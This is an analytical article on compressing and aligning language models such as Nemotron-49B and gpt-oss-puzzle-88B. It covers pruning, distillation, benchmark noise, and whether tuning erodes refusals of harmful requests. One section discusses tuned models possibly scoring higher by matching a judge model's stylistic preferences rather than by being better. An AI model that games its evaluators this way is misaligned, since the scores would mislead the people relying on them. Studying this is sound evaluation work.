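# Aligning compressed language models: gains over the parent model and effects on safety

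## Compression, alignment and what it means to exceed a parent

Model compression turns a trained language model, called the parent, into a child model that is smaller or needs less computation. Engineers normally expect the child to be slightly worse. But *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compressed NVIDIA model that scored higher than its parent on some benchmarks after a further round of tuning on only 25 million tokens of text. The gain may have come from the compression or the tuning, or the benchmarks may be too coarse to distinguish parent from child. Scores for answer quality also don't show whether the child still refuses the harmful requests that its parent refused.

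Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first pretrain the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Pretraining Llama-3.1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, took more than 15 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. A model with further tuning answers that it is Paris.

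Training is a one-time cost, but the operator pays to run the model on every request. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, while a single NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes. The chip also has to hold the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token and so grows with the conversation. Reasoning models have made this worse because they write long passages of working before they answer. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, give these long traces as the reason to compress. They caution that a model that produces tokens twice as fast saves nothing if it also writes twice as many.

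### Pruning, distillation and quantization

Pruning removes parts of the trained network, which may be single weights, channels (the intermediate values inside a layer), whole layers, or experts (the parallel sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model). The engineer has to estimate which parts matter least. In the Puzzle method, a channel's contribution is the size of its activation multiplied by the length of the weight vector that carries it onward. Suppose a layer has three channels with activations of 2, 0.1 and 1, and weight vectors of length 0.5, 3 and 0.4. Their contributions are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.4, so the engineer removes the second channel, even though its weight vector is the longest. In practice, the engineer averages each channel's contribution over many tokens of sample text before pruning.

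Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the output of a teacher. After pruning, the teacher is usually the parent and the student is the damaged child, and the training serves as recovery training. The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions for the next token:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the parent's probability for token i, qᵢ is the child's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has three tokens, and the parent assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the child assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.7 ln(1.4) + 0.2 ln(0.667) + 0.1 ln(0.5), or about 0.085. If training moves the child to 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, the loss falls to 0.001. Distillation needs so little data partly because the parent provides a probability for every token in the vocabulary, whereas ordinary text provides only the token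 that came next.

In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut a 15-billion-parameter model to roughly 8 billion parameters by removing neurons, attention heads and embedding channels. The KL loss was 6.33 immediately after pruning and 0.37 after retraining on 1.8 billion tokens. When they kept the embedding channels, the loss started lower, at 5.07, but ended higher, at 0.42, so the loss immediately after pruning is a poor guide to the quality of the retrained model.

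A child that reached a loss of zero would give exactly its parent's probabilities. Distillation from the parent therefore trains the child to match the parent and offers no obvious way to exceed it, though an inexact copy can still score slightly higher on a particular test. This argument applies less neatly to other forms of distillation. A teacher, which need not be the student's parent, can write complete answers that the student then trains on as ordinary text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. Lambert describes several recent models that learn from multiple specialist teachers in this way.

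Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits and leaves its structure unchanged. For example, a 4-bit format might allow whole numbers from −7 to 7. With a step of 0.1, it stores the weights 0.70, −0.32 and 0.04 as 7, −3 and 0, which stand for 0.70, −0.30 and 0. An 8-bit format with integers from −127 to 127 can cover the same range with a step of about 0.0055, which rounds the smallest weight to 0.039 instead of 0. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Engineers can also quantize activations and the key-value cache. Simple rounding involves no training, so any change in behaviour comes only from the lost precision.

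### Tuning, and two meanings of alignment

Supervised instruction tuning trains a base model further on pairs of requests and good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but developers normally compute it only on the answer, so that the model learns to write answers without also learning to imitate users. Fixed markers around each message show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The amount of data varies widely. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

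Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model. If c and r are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers since the start, the loss is −ln σ(β(c − r)), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move. At the start, c and r are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a rise of 2 for the chosen answer and a fall of 3 for the rejected one reduce the loss to 0.47. Because the loss depends only on the gap between c and r, it can fall even when both answers become less probable. This often happens in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling further.

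In reinforcement learning from a reward model, developers first train the reward model on comparisons between answers, so that it gives each answer a single score. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, again measured by the KL divergence. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times this drift. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model.

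The term "alignment" covers two aims. Helpfulness alignment moves a model toward answers that people or a reward model prefer. Safety alignment moves it toward refusing harmful requests and avoiding other harmful behaviour. Early work often pursued the two together, which may be why they share a name, but a developer can easily align a model for helpfulness without aligning it for safety.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released about 7,000 preference pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used it to tune Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The data contain no unsafe prompts or responses, because an earlier collection effort had excluded them. The paper compares its aligned models on three benchmarks, all of which concern helpfulness. The reward model scored 95.1 out of 100 on a test of preferring refusals to compliance, but the tuning prompts included no harmful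 requests to which this preference could apply.

The Puzzle paper uses "alignment" in the same way, to mean instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and reports the results as knowledge and chat scores. Those scores do not measure the attack success rate, which is found by sending the model harmful requests and counting the share it complies with.

### The four models a fair test needs

Let P be the parent's score on some benchmark and C the child's after compression and recovery training. Let A(X) be the score of model X after a given alignment. A fair test then needs four scores, here with invented values:

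| | Before alignment | After the same alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | P = 70 | A(P) = 84 |
| Child | C = 66 | A(C) = 78 |

The lead that a developer can announce is the aligned child's score minus the original parent's, and it has two parts:

A(C) − P = (C − P) + (A(C) − C)

With these values the lead is 8 points, from a loss of 4 in compression and a gain of 12 in alignment. The matched comparison, A(C) − A(P), is −6. The 8-point lead is the relevant figure for an operator choosing between the old model and the new one. The matched comparison shows whether compression produced a better model, and here it produced a worse one. The two figures differ by A(P) − P, which is what the parent would have gained from the same alignment treatment. If the aligned parent had scored only 72, the child would have led by 6 on equal terms, which would point to a benefit from compression or recovery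 training.

A(P) is also the easiest of the four scores to leave out, since a team that wants a cheap model has little use for a newly aligned expensive one. But the omission can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues worked with an uncompressed model, so their results give A(P) − P directly for a parent of this kind. On Arena Hard, a chat benchmark in which another language model judges the answers, their best recipe raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 55.7 to 85.0, a gain of 29 points without compression. A different reinforcement learning algorithm reached only 58.6, and three versions of DPO ended near 53, slightly below the starting score. Measuring a parent's potential gain therefore requires running the same recipe on the parent, because the benchmark and the general type of tuning are not enough to predict it.

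Meta had already tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct before it was compressed. Many parent models in compression work have also been tuned already, so "before alignment" often means before a second round of alignment.

When running the same recipe on parent and child, it is easy to hold the prompts, the reward model and the number of tokens fixed, but the best learning rate may differ between the two models. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates on a new base model and then several random seeds at the best settings. A team that does this for the child but trains the parent only once is comparing the best of many runs with a single run. Recovery training can also make the comparison unfair, because it trains the child on tokens the parent has not seen, up to 45 billion in the Puzzle work. This matters little if the training is pure distillation from the parent, because a parent distilled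 from itself would start at zero loss and have nothing to learn. If the training includes new answers or a stronger teacher, a strict test would give the parent those as well.

### Telling a lead from noise

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and another equally good sample would have given a somewhat different score. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

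where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it beside every score, and takes 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% interval. For a difference between two models with independent errors, the squares of the two standard errors add, so the error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of one score.

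When both models answer the same questions, an analyst can estimate the difference between them more precisely by comparing their scores question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of a single score. The table applies both calculations to two models that score near 80%.

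| Benchmark | Questions | SE of one score | Lead needed, unpaired | Lead needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 3.1 points | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

A child's 2-point lead over its parent is some evidence of a real gain on MATH, but little on HumanEval. Some of the noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently on a second try, and averaging several answers per question reduces it. For a model that scores about 50% on HumanEval, Wang estimates that averaging answers and pairing the two models' results by question together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A parent and its child should be a favourable case because they are more alike than most pairs of models.

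These standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small. The formula also treats the two models as fixed. If the developers repeated the tuning with another random seed, they would get a different model with a different score, and adding more questions would not measure that variation.

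On benchmarks where a judge rates answers or picks a winner, the observed variance of the ratings replaces p(1 − p). Arena Hard's published intervals extend nearly 3 points either side for a mid-table model, too narrow to account for a 29-point gain. What improved is less certain, because human raters and model judges both tend to favour longer answers, and Wang and colleagues' best model wrote answers 27% longer than its starting point. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since the model's score also rose from 38.1 to 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that corrects for length.

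The same formula works for refusals. If a model complies with 5% of 200 harmful requests, the standard error is 1.5 points and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%. A test of that size might well fail to detect that a child model complies twice as often as its parent, which is one reason to compare the two models request by request.

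## Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B: a lead gained with 25 million tokens

Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B (Nemotron-49B for short) is a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. After a short round of alignment, it scored 82.1 on Arena Hard, compared with 71.7 for its parent. Bercovich and colleagues published the parent's score and Nemotron-49B's scores before and after alignment, but a fair test also needs the parent's score after the same alignment, which they did not give it. Their recipe came from HelpSteer2-Preference, whose developers had used it on an uncompressed Llama model, and those results allow a rough estimate of the missing score.

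### How Puzzle builds the child

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers, each with two parts. Attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes every token separately. Puzzle can keep each part or replace it with something that needs less compute or memory. Attention has six options: the original with its eight key-value heads, versions with four, two or one (which need a smaller key-value cache), a single linear layer, or nothing. The feed-forward network has nine: the original, six narrower versions that keep between 87% and 10% of its width, a linear layer, or nothing. That makes 54 combinations per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them, so Puzzle estimates the quality of a whole model from the quality of its parts.

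The engineers first train a library of substitutes by blockwise distillation. Each substitute receives the input that the original part received inside the parent, and learns to reproduce the original's output. If oₚ is the parent block's output and o꜀ the child block's, the loss is

L = MSE(oₚ, o꜀) / MSE(oₚ, 0)

where MSE is the mean squared error. For a parent output of (3, 4) and a child output of (3, 3), the loss is 0.5/12.5, or 0.04. A block that produced only zeros would have a loss of 1, whatever the usual size of the outputs in that layer.

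Every substitute gets its input from the parent, so none depends on another and the engineers can train them all in parallel. They also train the attention and feed-forward substitutes separately, keeping the parent's version of the other part frozen. For the 70B model, this takes at most 15 × 80 = 1,200 small training jobs, compared with 54 × 80 = 4,320 for training every combination. Training the library takes about 1 billion tokens of text.

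The engineers score every substitute in every layer by putting it into an otherwise intact parent and measuring how far the next-token predictions move, using the KL divergence on a validation corpus. They estimate the damage to a complete child by adding up its blocks' scores. This estimate is approximate because a change in one layer alters the input to all the later ones.

The score used to select blocks affects which abilities the child keeps. In an experiment on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bercovich and colleagues scored blocks by their accuracy on half the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The resulting child scored 66.24 on the other half, compared with 64.94 for a child built with KL scores. But the MMLU-scored child did worse on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, with 7.57 against 8.06. Both children came from the same library of trained blocks,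 so the choice of blocks alone raised the knowledge score and lowered the chat score.

A mixed-integer program then picks one combination for each layer. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the child uses option j in layer i and 0 if it does not, and let dᵢⱼ be that option's KL score. The program finds the choice that minimizes

Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every layer i

while keeping total memory, throughput and latency within set limits. The running times come from measurements on the target chip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has two layers which each take 10 milliseconds, and that the limit is 10 in total. Halving both layers meets the limit at a cost of 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. Removing the first layer and keeping the second whole also meets it, at a cost of 0.05, so the program chooses that. Real solutions are similarly uneven. In the earlier Nemotron-51B, a child of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct,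 layers 16 to 42 stayed at full size and most of the savings came from the layers on either side.

A standard solver finds a good solution in seconds, and the search clearly matters. After distillation on 10 billion tokens, Nemotron-51B scored 79.7 on MMLU, while an equally fast model built from randomly chosen blocks in the same library scored 66.0.

The child's blocks learned from the parent's activations, but in the assembled model each block receives the output of an altered block before it, and the errors can build up. The last step, global distillation, therefore trains the whole child to match the parent's predictions and internal activations. The engineers left out the ordinary next-token loss because it usually made the model worse. In a trial on 5 billion tokens, adding it to the other two losses lowered the average of MMLU and MT-Bench (rescaled to 100) from 84.16 to 83.03. Nemotron-49B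 had therefore been trained almost entirely to imitate its parent before the alignment stage, so there was no obvious way for it to have become better than the parent by then.

| Stage | Tokens | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the Llama parent | over 15 trillion | 100% |
| Blockwise distillation | 1 billion | 0.007% |
| Global distillation | 40 to 45 billion | 0.3% |
| Extra long-context training (Nemotron-49B only) | 10 billion | 0.07% |
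| Alignment (Nemotron-49B only) | 25 million | 0.0002% |

Nemotron-49B recovered much of the performance lost in compression early on, reaching 98.5% of its parent's combined score on MMLU and MT-Bench after 2.9 billion tokens of global distillation.

### A loss of 5.9 points and a gain of 16.3

The alignment experiment uses three benchmarks. MMLU has about 14,000 questions with fixed answers across 57 subjects. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and a language model grades each answer from 1 to 10. Arena Hard has 500 difficult requests from real users, more than half of them about programming. For Arena Hard, a judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the tested model's win rate.

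| | MMLU | MT-Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) | 81.66 | 8.84 | 71.7 |
| Child before alignment | 81.03 | 8.77 | 65.8 |
| Child after alignment | 80.98 | 9.21 | 82.1 |
| Change from compression | −0.63 | −0.07 | −5.9 |
| Change from alignment | −0.05 | +0.44 | +16.3 |
| Child's final lead | −0.68 | +0.37 | +10.4 |

On Arena Hard, compression and recovery training lowered the child's score by 5.9 points, and alignment then raised it by 16.3. Both changes are too large to be noise, since the benchmark's intervals extend at most about 3 points either side. Before alignment, the child scored about 8% below its parent on Arena Hard but less than 1% below it on MMLU, so the damage was much clearer on difficult open-ended requests than on a knowledge test. NVIDIA's headline figure for Puzzle, that the child keeps 98.4% of its parent's accuracy, is an average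 over eleven benchmarks for Nemotron-51B that excludes Arena Hard.

Alignment with 25 million tokens barely changed the child model's MMLU score, which suggests that its factual knowledge stayed the same. The score fell by 0.05 points, or about seven questions, and even the earlier loss of 0.63 points is close to the smallest difference that a test of this size can detect.

The MT-Bench lead is harder to judge because scores on that benchmark vary considerably. Bercovich and colleagues report two scores, 8.67 and 8.61, for what appears to be the same model, Nemotron-51B before global distillation. Another child model, built to similar limits, scored 8.98 before any global distillation, slightly above its parent's 8.93, even though its MMLU score was 3 points below its parent's. The aligned Nemotron-49B's lead of 0.37 is larger than these differences, but not by much.

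Nemotron-51B also appears to beat its parent, which would be important if the result held up, because this model went through distillation only. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, it scored 81.88 with a chat-style prompt and its parent scored 81.58, or 1,080 correct answers against 1,076. The standard error of either score is 1.1 points, and the child's lead of 0.3 points is smaller than the 2 points or so that a paired comparison would need to show a real difference. With the usual prompt, the child scored lower than its parent on the same problems, at 91.43 against 92.04, a difference of eight answers. Its only other lead among the eleven benchmarks is 0.06 on MT-Bench, the same size as the gap between the two scores for the undistilled model.

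A larger Puzzle child surpassed its parent in mathematics before any alignment. NVIDIA derived a 253-billion-parameter model from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, distilled it on 65 billion tokens, and then, according to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), trained it on another 88 billion tokens of pretraining text. It scored 80.4 on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, against 69.6 for the parent, but half a point lower than the parent on MMLU. The parent never trained on those 88 billion tokens, which are a much more plausible source of the mathematical gain than the removal of layers. With the same extra training, the parent might have gained as much.

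### The same recipe on an uncompressed model

Bercovich and colleagues cite HelpSteer2-Preference as the source of their "RLHF and instruction-tuning recipe" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), but they do not specify the algorithm. This matters because HelpSteer2-Preference compares five ways to tune Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and only one produced a large gain.

All five start from the same human judgments. Three to five annotators compared two answers to each prompt and marked one as slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments, then discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no overall preference. This left 6,766 pairs for training.

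They used the pairs to train a reward model with a loss they call scaled Bradley-Terry. Let r꜀ and rᵣ be the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. The loss is

L = −m ln σ(r꜀ − rᵣ)

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same formula without m. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one. If it wrongly scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the losses are 1.31 and 3.94. Training therefore corrects mistakes most strongly on clear-cut pairs, which is sensible because annotators are least likely to have mislabelled those. An older alternative puts m inside the function, as −ln σ(r꜀ − rᵣ − m). For a strong preference and a correct lead of 1 point, its loss is 2.13, so it heavily penalizes a correct ranking because the lead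 is too small.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with a known better answer, the reward model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, while those trained with the two alternatives each scored 91.5. Wang and colleagues raised the final reward model's score to 94.1 by first training it to predict helpfulness ratings and, at the end, extrapolating the change in its weights slightly beyond where training had stopped.

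The algorithm with the large gain was REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. For each prompt, the language model writes four answers, and each receives a reward Rᵢ, which is the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training signal for answer i is its advantage over the other three:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − ⅓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

Suppose the four answers receive rewards of −5, −7, −6 and −10. For each answer in turn, the other three average −7.67, −7, −7.33 and −6. Subtracting these averages from the rewards gives advantages of 2.67, 0, 1.33 and −4, so training makes the first and third answers more likely and the fourth less likely, and leaves the second alone. The rewards can all be negative because subtracting the average of the other answers cancels any constant that belongs to the prompt. A Bradley-Terry reward model leaves that constant undetermined, since it can only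 rank answers to the same prompt.

PPO, a more common reinforcement learning algorithm, replaces that average with a prediction from another network, called the critic. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO did worse because of errors in the critic. DPO trains only on the original pairs, most of which came from older NVIDIA models rather than the Llama model being tuned.

| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, uncompressed | Arena Hard | Change | MT-Bench | Average answer (characters) |
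|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 55.7 | | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| DPO (three versions) | 52.6 to 52.9 | about −3 | 8.58 to 8.74 | 1,497 to 1,515 |
| PPO | 58.6 | +2.9 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | +29.3 | 8.98 | 2,200 |

The child's gain of 16.3 points suggests that NVIDIA also used REINFORCE for Nemotron-49B, since no other method in the table produced a gain close to that size. The token budget is also consistent with REINFORCE. The best REINFORCE run lasted 95 steps, and if each step used 64 prompts, the model wrote about 24,000 answers. At roughly four characters per token, those answers total about 13 million tokens, not counting the prompts. That is the same order of magnitude as 25 million, although a DPO run on the same data would have used a similar number.

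An uncompressed 70B model therefore gained nearly twice as many points as Nemotron-49B from what was probably the same recipe, and finished with a higher score, so a large gain on Arena Hard does not require compression. It is less clear how the recipe would have affected Nemotron-49B's actual parent, which is a later release than Llama 3.1 and started 16 points higher.

One way to estimate this is to convert the win rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a gain of 10 points is harder from 80 than from 50. Alignment raised the child by 0.87 on this scale, and REINFORCE raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by 1.51. The parent of Nemotron-49B would need to gain 0.59 to match its aligned child, about two-thirds of the child's own gain. If it gained 0.87, it would score about 86 and lead the child by nearly 4 points.

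The parent would probably gain less than the child did. Some of the child's 16.3-point gain may be recovery of the 5.9 points it lost in compression, and the parent had no such loss. Meta may also have already taught Llama 3.3 some of what the recipe teaches, which would fit its higher starting score. The estimate also combines scores from two papers. Wang and colleagues used a GPT-4 Turbo model as the Arena Hard judge and took their starting score of 55.7 from a public leaderboard, whereas Bercovich and colleagues name no judge. The two papers also report different MT-Bench scores for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 8.22 in one and 8.93 in the other. That difference of 0.71 is larger than the child's entire gain from alignment, so MT-Bench scores from the two papers cannot be compared directly. The same could be true of Arena Hard to some extent.

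Even so, it would be surprising if the parent gained nothing from the same recipe, and a gain of 10.4 points would erase the child's lead. Most likely, alignment produced the whole lead and compression reduced it.

### What the judges reward

Both large gains are in scores given by a judge model, and tests with fixed answers show no similar improvement. After REINFORCE, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct moved from 82.2 to 82.4 on MMLU, from 91.6 to 90.9 on GSM8K, and from 80.5 to 83.5 on the programming test HumanEval. The HumanEval gain amounts to five more problems out of 164, which is within noise. Nemotron-49B's MMLU score also stayed flat.

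The training data make the Arena Hard result even more curious. The prompts came from an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which excluded prompts containing program code because its annotators lacked the expertise to assess it. Yet more than half of Arena Hard consists of programming requests. Either the model learned general habits, such as following every instruction and checking details, that also improve answers about code, or it learned to present its answers in a way the judge prefers.

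Length is the most obvious candidate for such a preference. REINFORCE produced the longest answers, and the four rows of the table above rank in the same order by length as by Arena Hard score. The annotators contributed little to the added length. Their guidelines were to penalize unnecessary verbosity and choose the shorter answer in a tie, and in the earlier dataset the correlation between length and helpfulness was only 0.08. DPO, which trained directly on the annotators' choices, made the answers shorter.

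Wang and colleagues reply that the extra text is meaningful, and point to the gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, which remained after that benchmark's correction for length. This is a good answer to the concern about length. Other models' results also support it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.2 on Arena Hard with answers that averaged 1,620 characters, shorter than those of the untuned Llama model. Even if length alone explained PPO's gain of 2.9 points for 114 extra characters, the same rate would explain only about 12 points of REINFORCE's 29-point gain.

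The additional text is sometimes useful. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", the REINFORCE model wrote out the letters in a numbered list and correctly answered three. The untuned model and the versions tuned with PPO and DPO all answered two without showing any working. Longer answers of this kind are better, and a correction for length might undervalue them.

The correction doesn't address a judge's other preferences, though, and there is evidence that these differ from people's. In one category of RewardBench, human annotators chose the better answer for some comparisons and GPT-4 chose it for others. Wang and colleagues compared their reward model with a rival whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the comparisons judged by people, but the rival led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those judged by GPT-4.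 A model can apparently learn to agree with GPT-4 without agreeing any better with people.

This makes REINFORCE's result somewhat more credible, because its reward model was trained on human preferences rather than the judge's. But the developers selected among saved versions of each model partly by MT-Bench score, so the selected version's score is probably slightly inflated. They also warn that the judge is weaker than some of the models it grades and may be unable to assess their best answers.

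Nobody has settled the matter for Nemotron-49B with human raters. NVIDIA ran a blind comparison of Nemotron-51B with its parent, in which three annotators judged each of 169 pairs of answers and found the models comparable. That supports the claim that compression did little harm to ordinary chat, but Nemotron-51B is a different compressed model and had not gone through the 25-million-token alignment. For the aligned Nemotron-49B, Bercovich and colleagues report neither answer lengths nor a length-corrected score. Part of its lead could therefore come from style, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

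### Safety data and safety tests

Over 95% of the recipe's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. Since the data exclude unsafe content, reinforcement learning gave the model no training in refusing harmful requests. The penalty for drifting from the starting model offers limited protection for existing refusal behaviour, because it is calculated only on answers to the dataset's prompts.

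Earlier work shows that this kind of tuning can change behaviour that the prompts do not cover. Wang, Dong and colleagues tuned a Llama 3 model with PPO on the HelpSteer2 prompts, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common falsehoods, fell from 60.3 to 56.3. They suspect that the prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions to keep the model's performance stable on that format. DPO on the same dataset raised the score to 63.2. The direction of the change depended on the algorithm, so one cannot safely assume whether REINFORCE would increase or reduce refusals.

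Puzzle's experiments show that a compressed model can lose a behaviour missing from its distillation text without any sign in the headline scores. Nemotron-51B was distilled on sequences of at most 8,000 tokens. On documents of 64,000 tokens it scored 11.6, against 78.1 for its parent, although its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed close to the parent's. Training on ten billion tokens of long documents prevented this loss in Nemotron-49B.

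However, Bercovich and colleagues also built a child using only English books from Project Gutenberg, most of them literary. Before any global distillation, it scored 64.5 on MMLU's science and mathematics questions, compared with 70.4 for a child built with varied text. The child kept most of the parent's scientific knowledge even though the books contained little science. Refusals might survive in the same way, or they might fail, as performance on long documents did. Finding out would require testing with harmful requests.

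The Puzzle paper has no such test. Its closest test is TruthfulQA, which covers false beliefs rather than harmful requests. Nemotron-51B scored 58.6 on it, and its parent scored 59.9.

The model card NVIDIA published with *Llama-3_1-Nemotron-51B-instruct* lists three forms of safety testing: an automated scan for weaknesses such as prompt injection, a content-safety dataset covering 13 categories of risk, and attempts by people to provoke harmful answers. It gives no scores and no comparison with the parent model. It warns that the model "demonstrates weakness to alignment-breaking attacks" and advises users to add separate safeguards.

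*Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1*, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, had much more training than the 49-billion-parameter model in the alignment experiment. Its model card describes supervised tuning on mathematics, code, reasoning and tool use, followed by several stages of reinforcement learning, and gives an Arena Hard score of 88.3. The accompanying dataset has about 30 million examples, of which 31,426, or 0.1%, concern safety. The released model's behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how 25 million tokens of helpfulness data affected refusals.

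The released model's card repeats the warning about alignment-breaking attacks and says that instruction tuning made the model more susceptible to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It reports no attack success rate for the compressed model or for its parent, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Without both figures, readers cannot tell whether the weakness came from NVIDIA's tuning, the compression before it, or the parent.

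## gpt-oss-puzzle-88B: reinforcement learning after pruning

In February 2026 NVIDIA applied Puzzle to a newer parent, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Bercovich and colleagues removed about a quarter of its parameters, distilled the child from the parent, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The resulting model, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, scores higher on average than its parent across eight benchmarks at each of three settings. Most of these benchmarks have answers that can be checked, so a judge model's bias towards certain styles affects the scores much less than it did on Arena Hard. But the child also writes longer answers, and extra length alone can raise a reasoning model's score.

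### Fewer experts and a shorter view of the text

The parent has 117 billion parameters in 36 layers. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of 128 experts, and a small network called the router picks four of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The experts make up about 98% of the model's parameters, and the chips have to hold all of them in memory, even those the router doesn't pick.

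To find out which experts matter least, the engineers removed them one at a time and measured the change in the layer's output:

sᵢ = average over x of MSE(f(x), f⁽ⁱ⁾(x))

Here f(x) is the output of the full layer for input x, and f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the output without expert i. They averaged this over 12,000 sequences of 8,000 tokens, then built versions of each layer that kept its best 8, 16, 32, 64, 96 or all 128 experts. The Puzzle solver chose a version for each layer, which removed 25% of the experts overall, mostly from later layers.

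NVIDIA also limited 8 of the parent's 18 full-attention layers, which can attend to the entire text, to a window of 8,192 tokens. The parent's other 18 layers see only the latest 128 tokens. With 131,072 tokens of text, the 18 full-attention layers originally store 18 × 131,072, or 2.36 million, token entries in the key-value cache. After the change, they store 10 × 131,072 + 8 × 8,192, or 1.38 million, about 40% fewer.

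The choice of which layers kept full attention strongly affected long-document reasoning. Puzzle's usual score measures how far a substitution moves the model's final activations, but most next-token predictions depend on nearby text, so this score can miss damage to long-range reading. The engineers instead measured the drop on AA-LCR, a benchmark of reasoning over long documents. In a trial where both versions kept 12 full-attention layers and used the same window size, the model scored 37 on AA-LCR with layers chosen this way and 17 with layers chosen by the usual score. The two versions scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at 79.40 and 79.26.

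### Distillation, then two runs of reinforcement learning

For distillation, the parent answered prompts from NVIDIA's post-training dataset, half at medium reasoning effort and half at high. The effort setting, which the user puts in the system prompt, controls how long the model reasons before it answers. The child then trained on 84 billion tokens, in about 2,500 updates of 33 million tokens each. The engineers froze the router and the experts, which left at most about 2 billion parameters to adjust, so the child could not easily regain knowledge lost with the deleted experts.

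The reinforcement learning also left the experts and router frozen. It used tasks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning whose answers a program can check. The engineers ran it twice from the distilled model with the same recipe, once with only high-effort problems and once with a balanced mix of efforts. The two runs changed answer length in different ways:

| Average answer (thousand tokens) | High effort | Medium | Low | High ÷ low |
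|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 13.05 | 3.05 | 1.35 | 9.7 |
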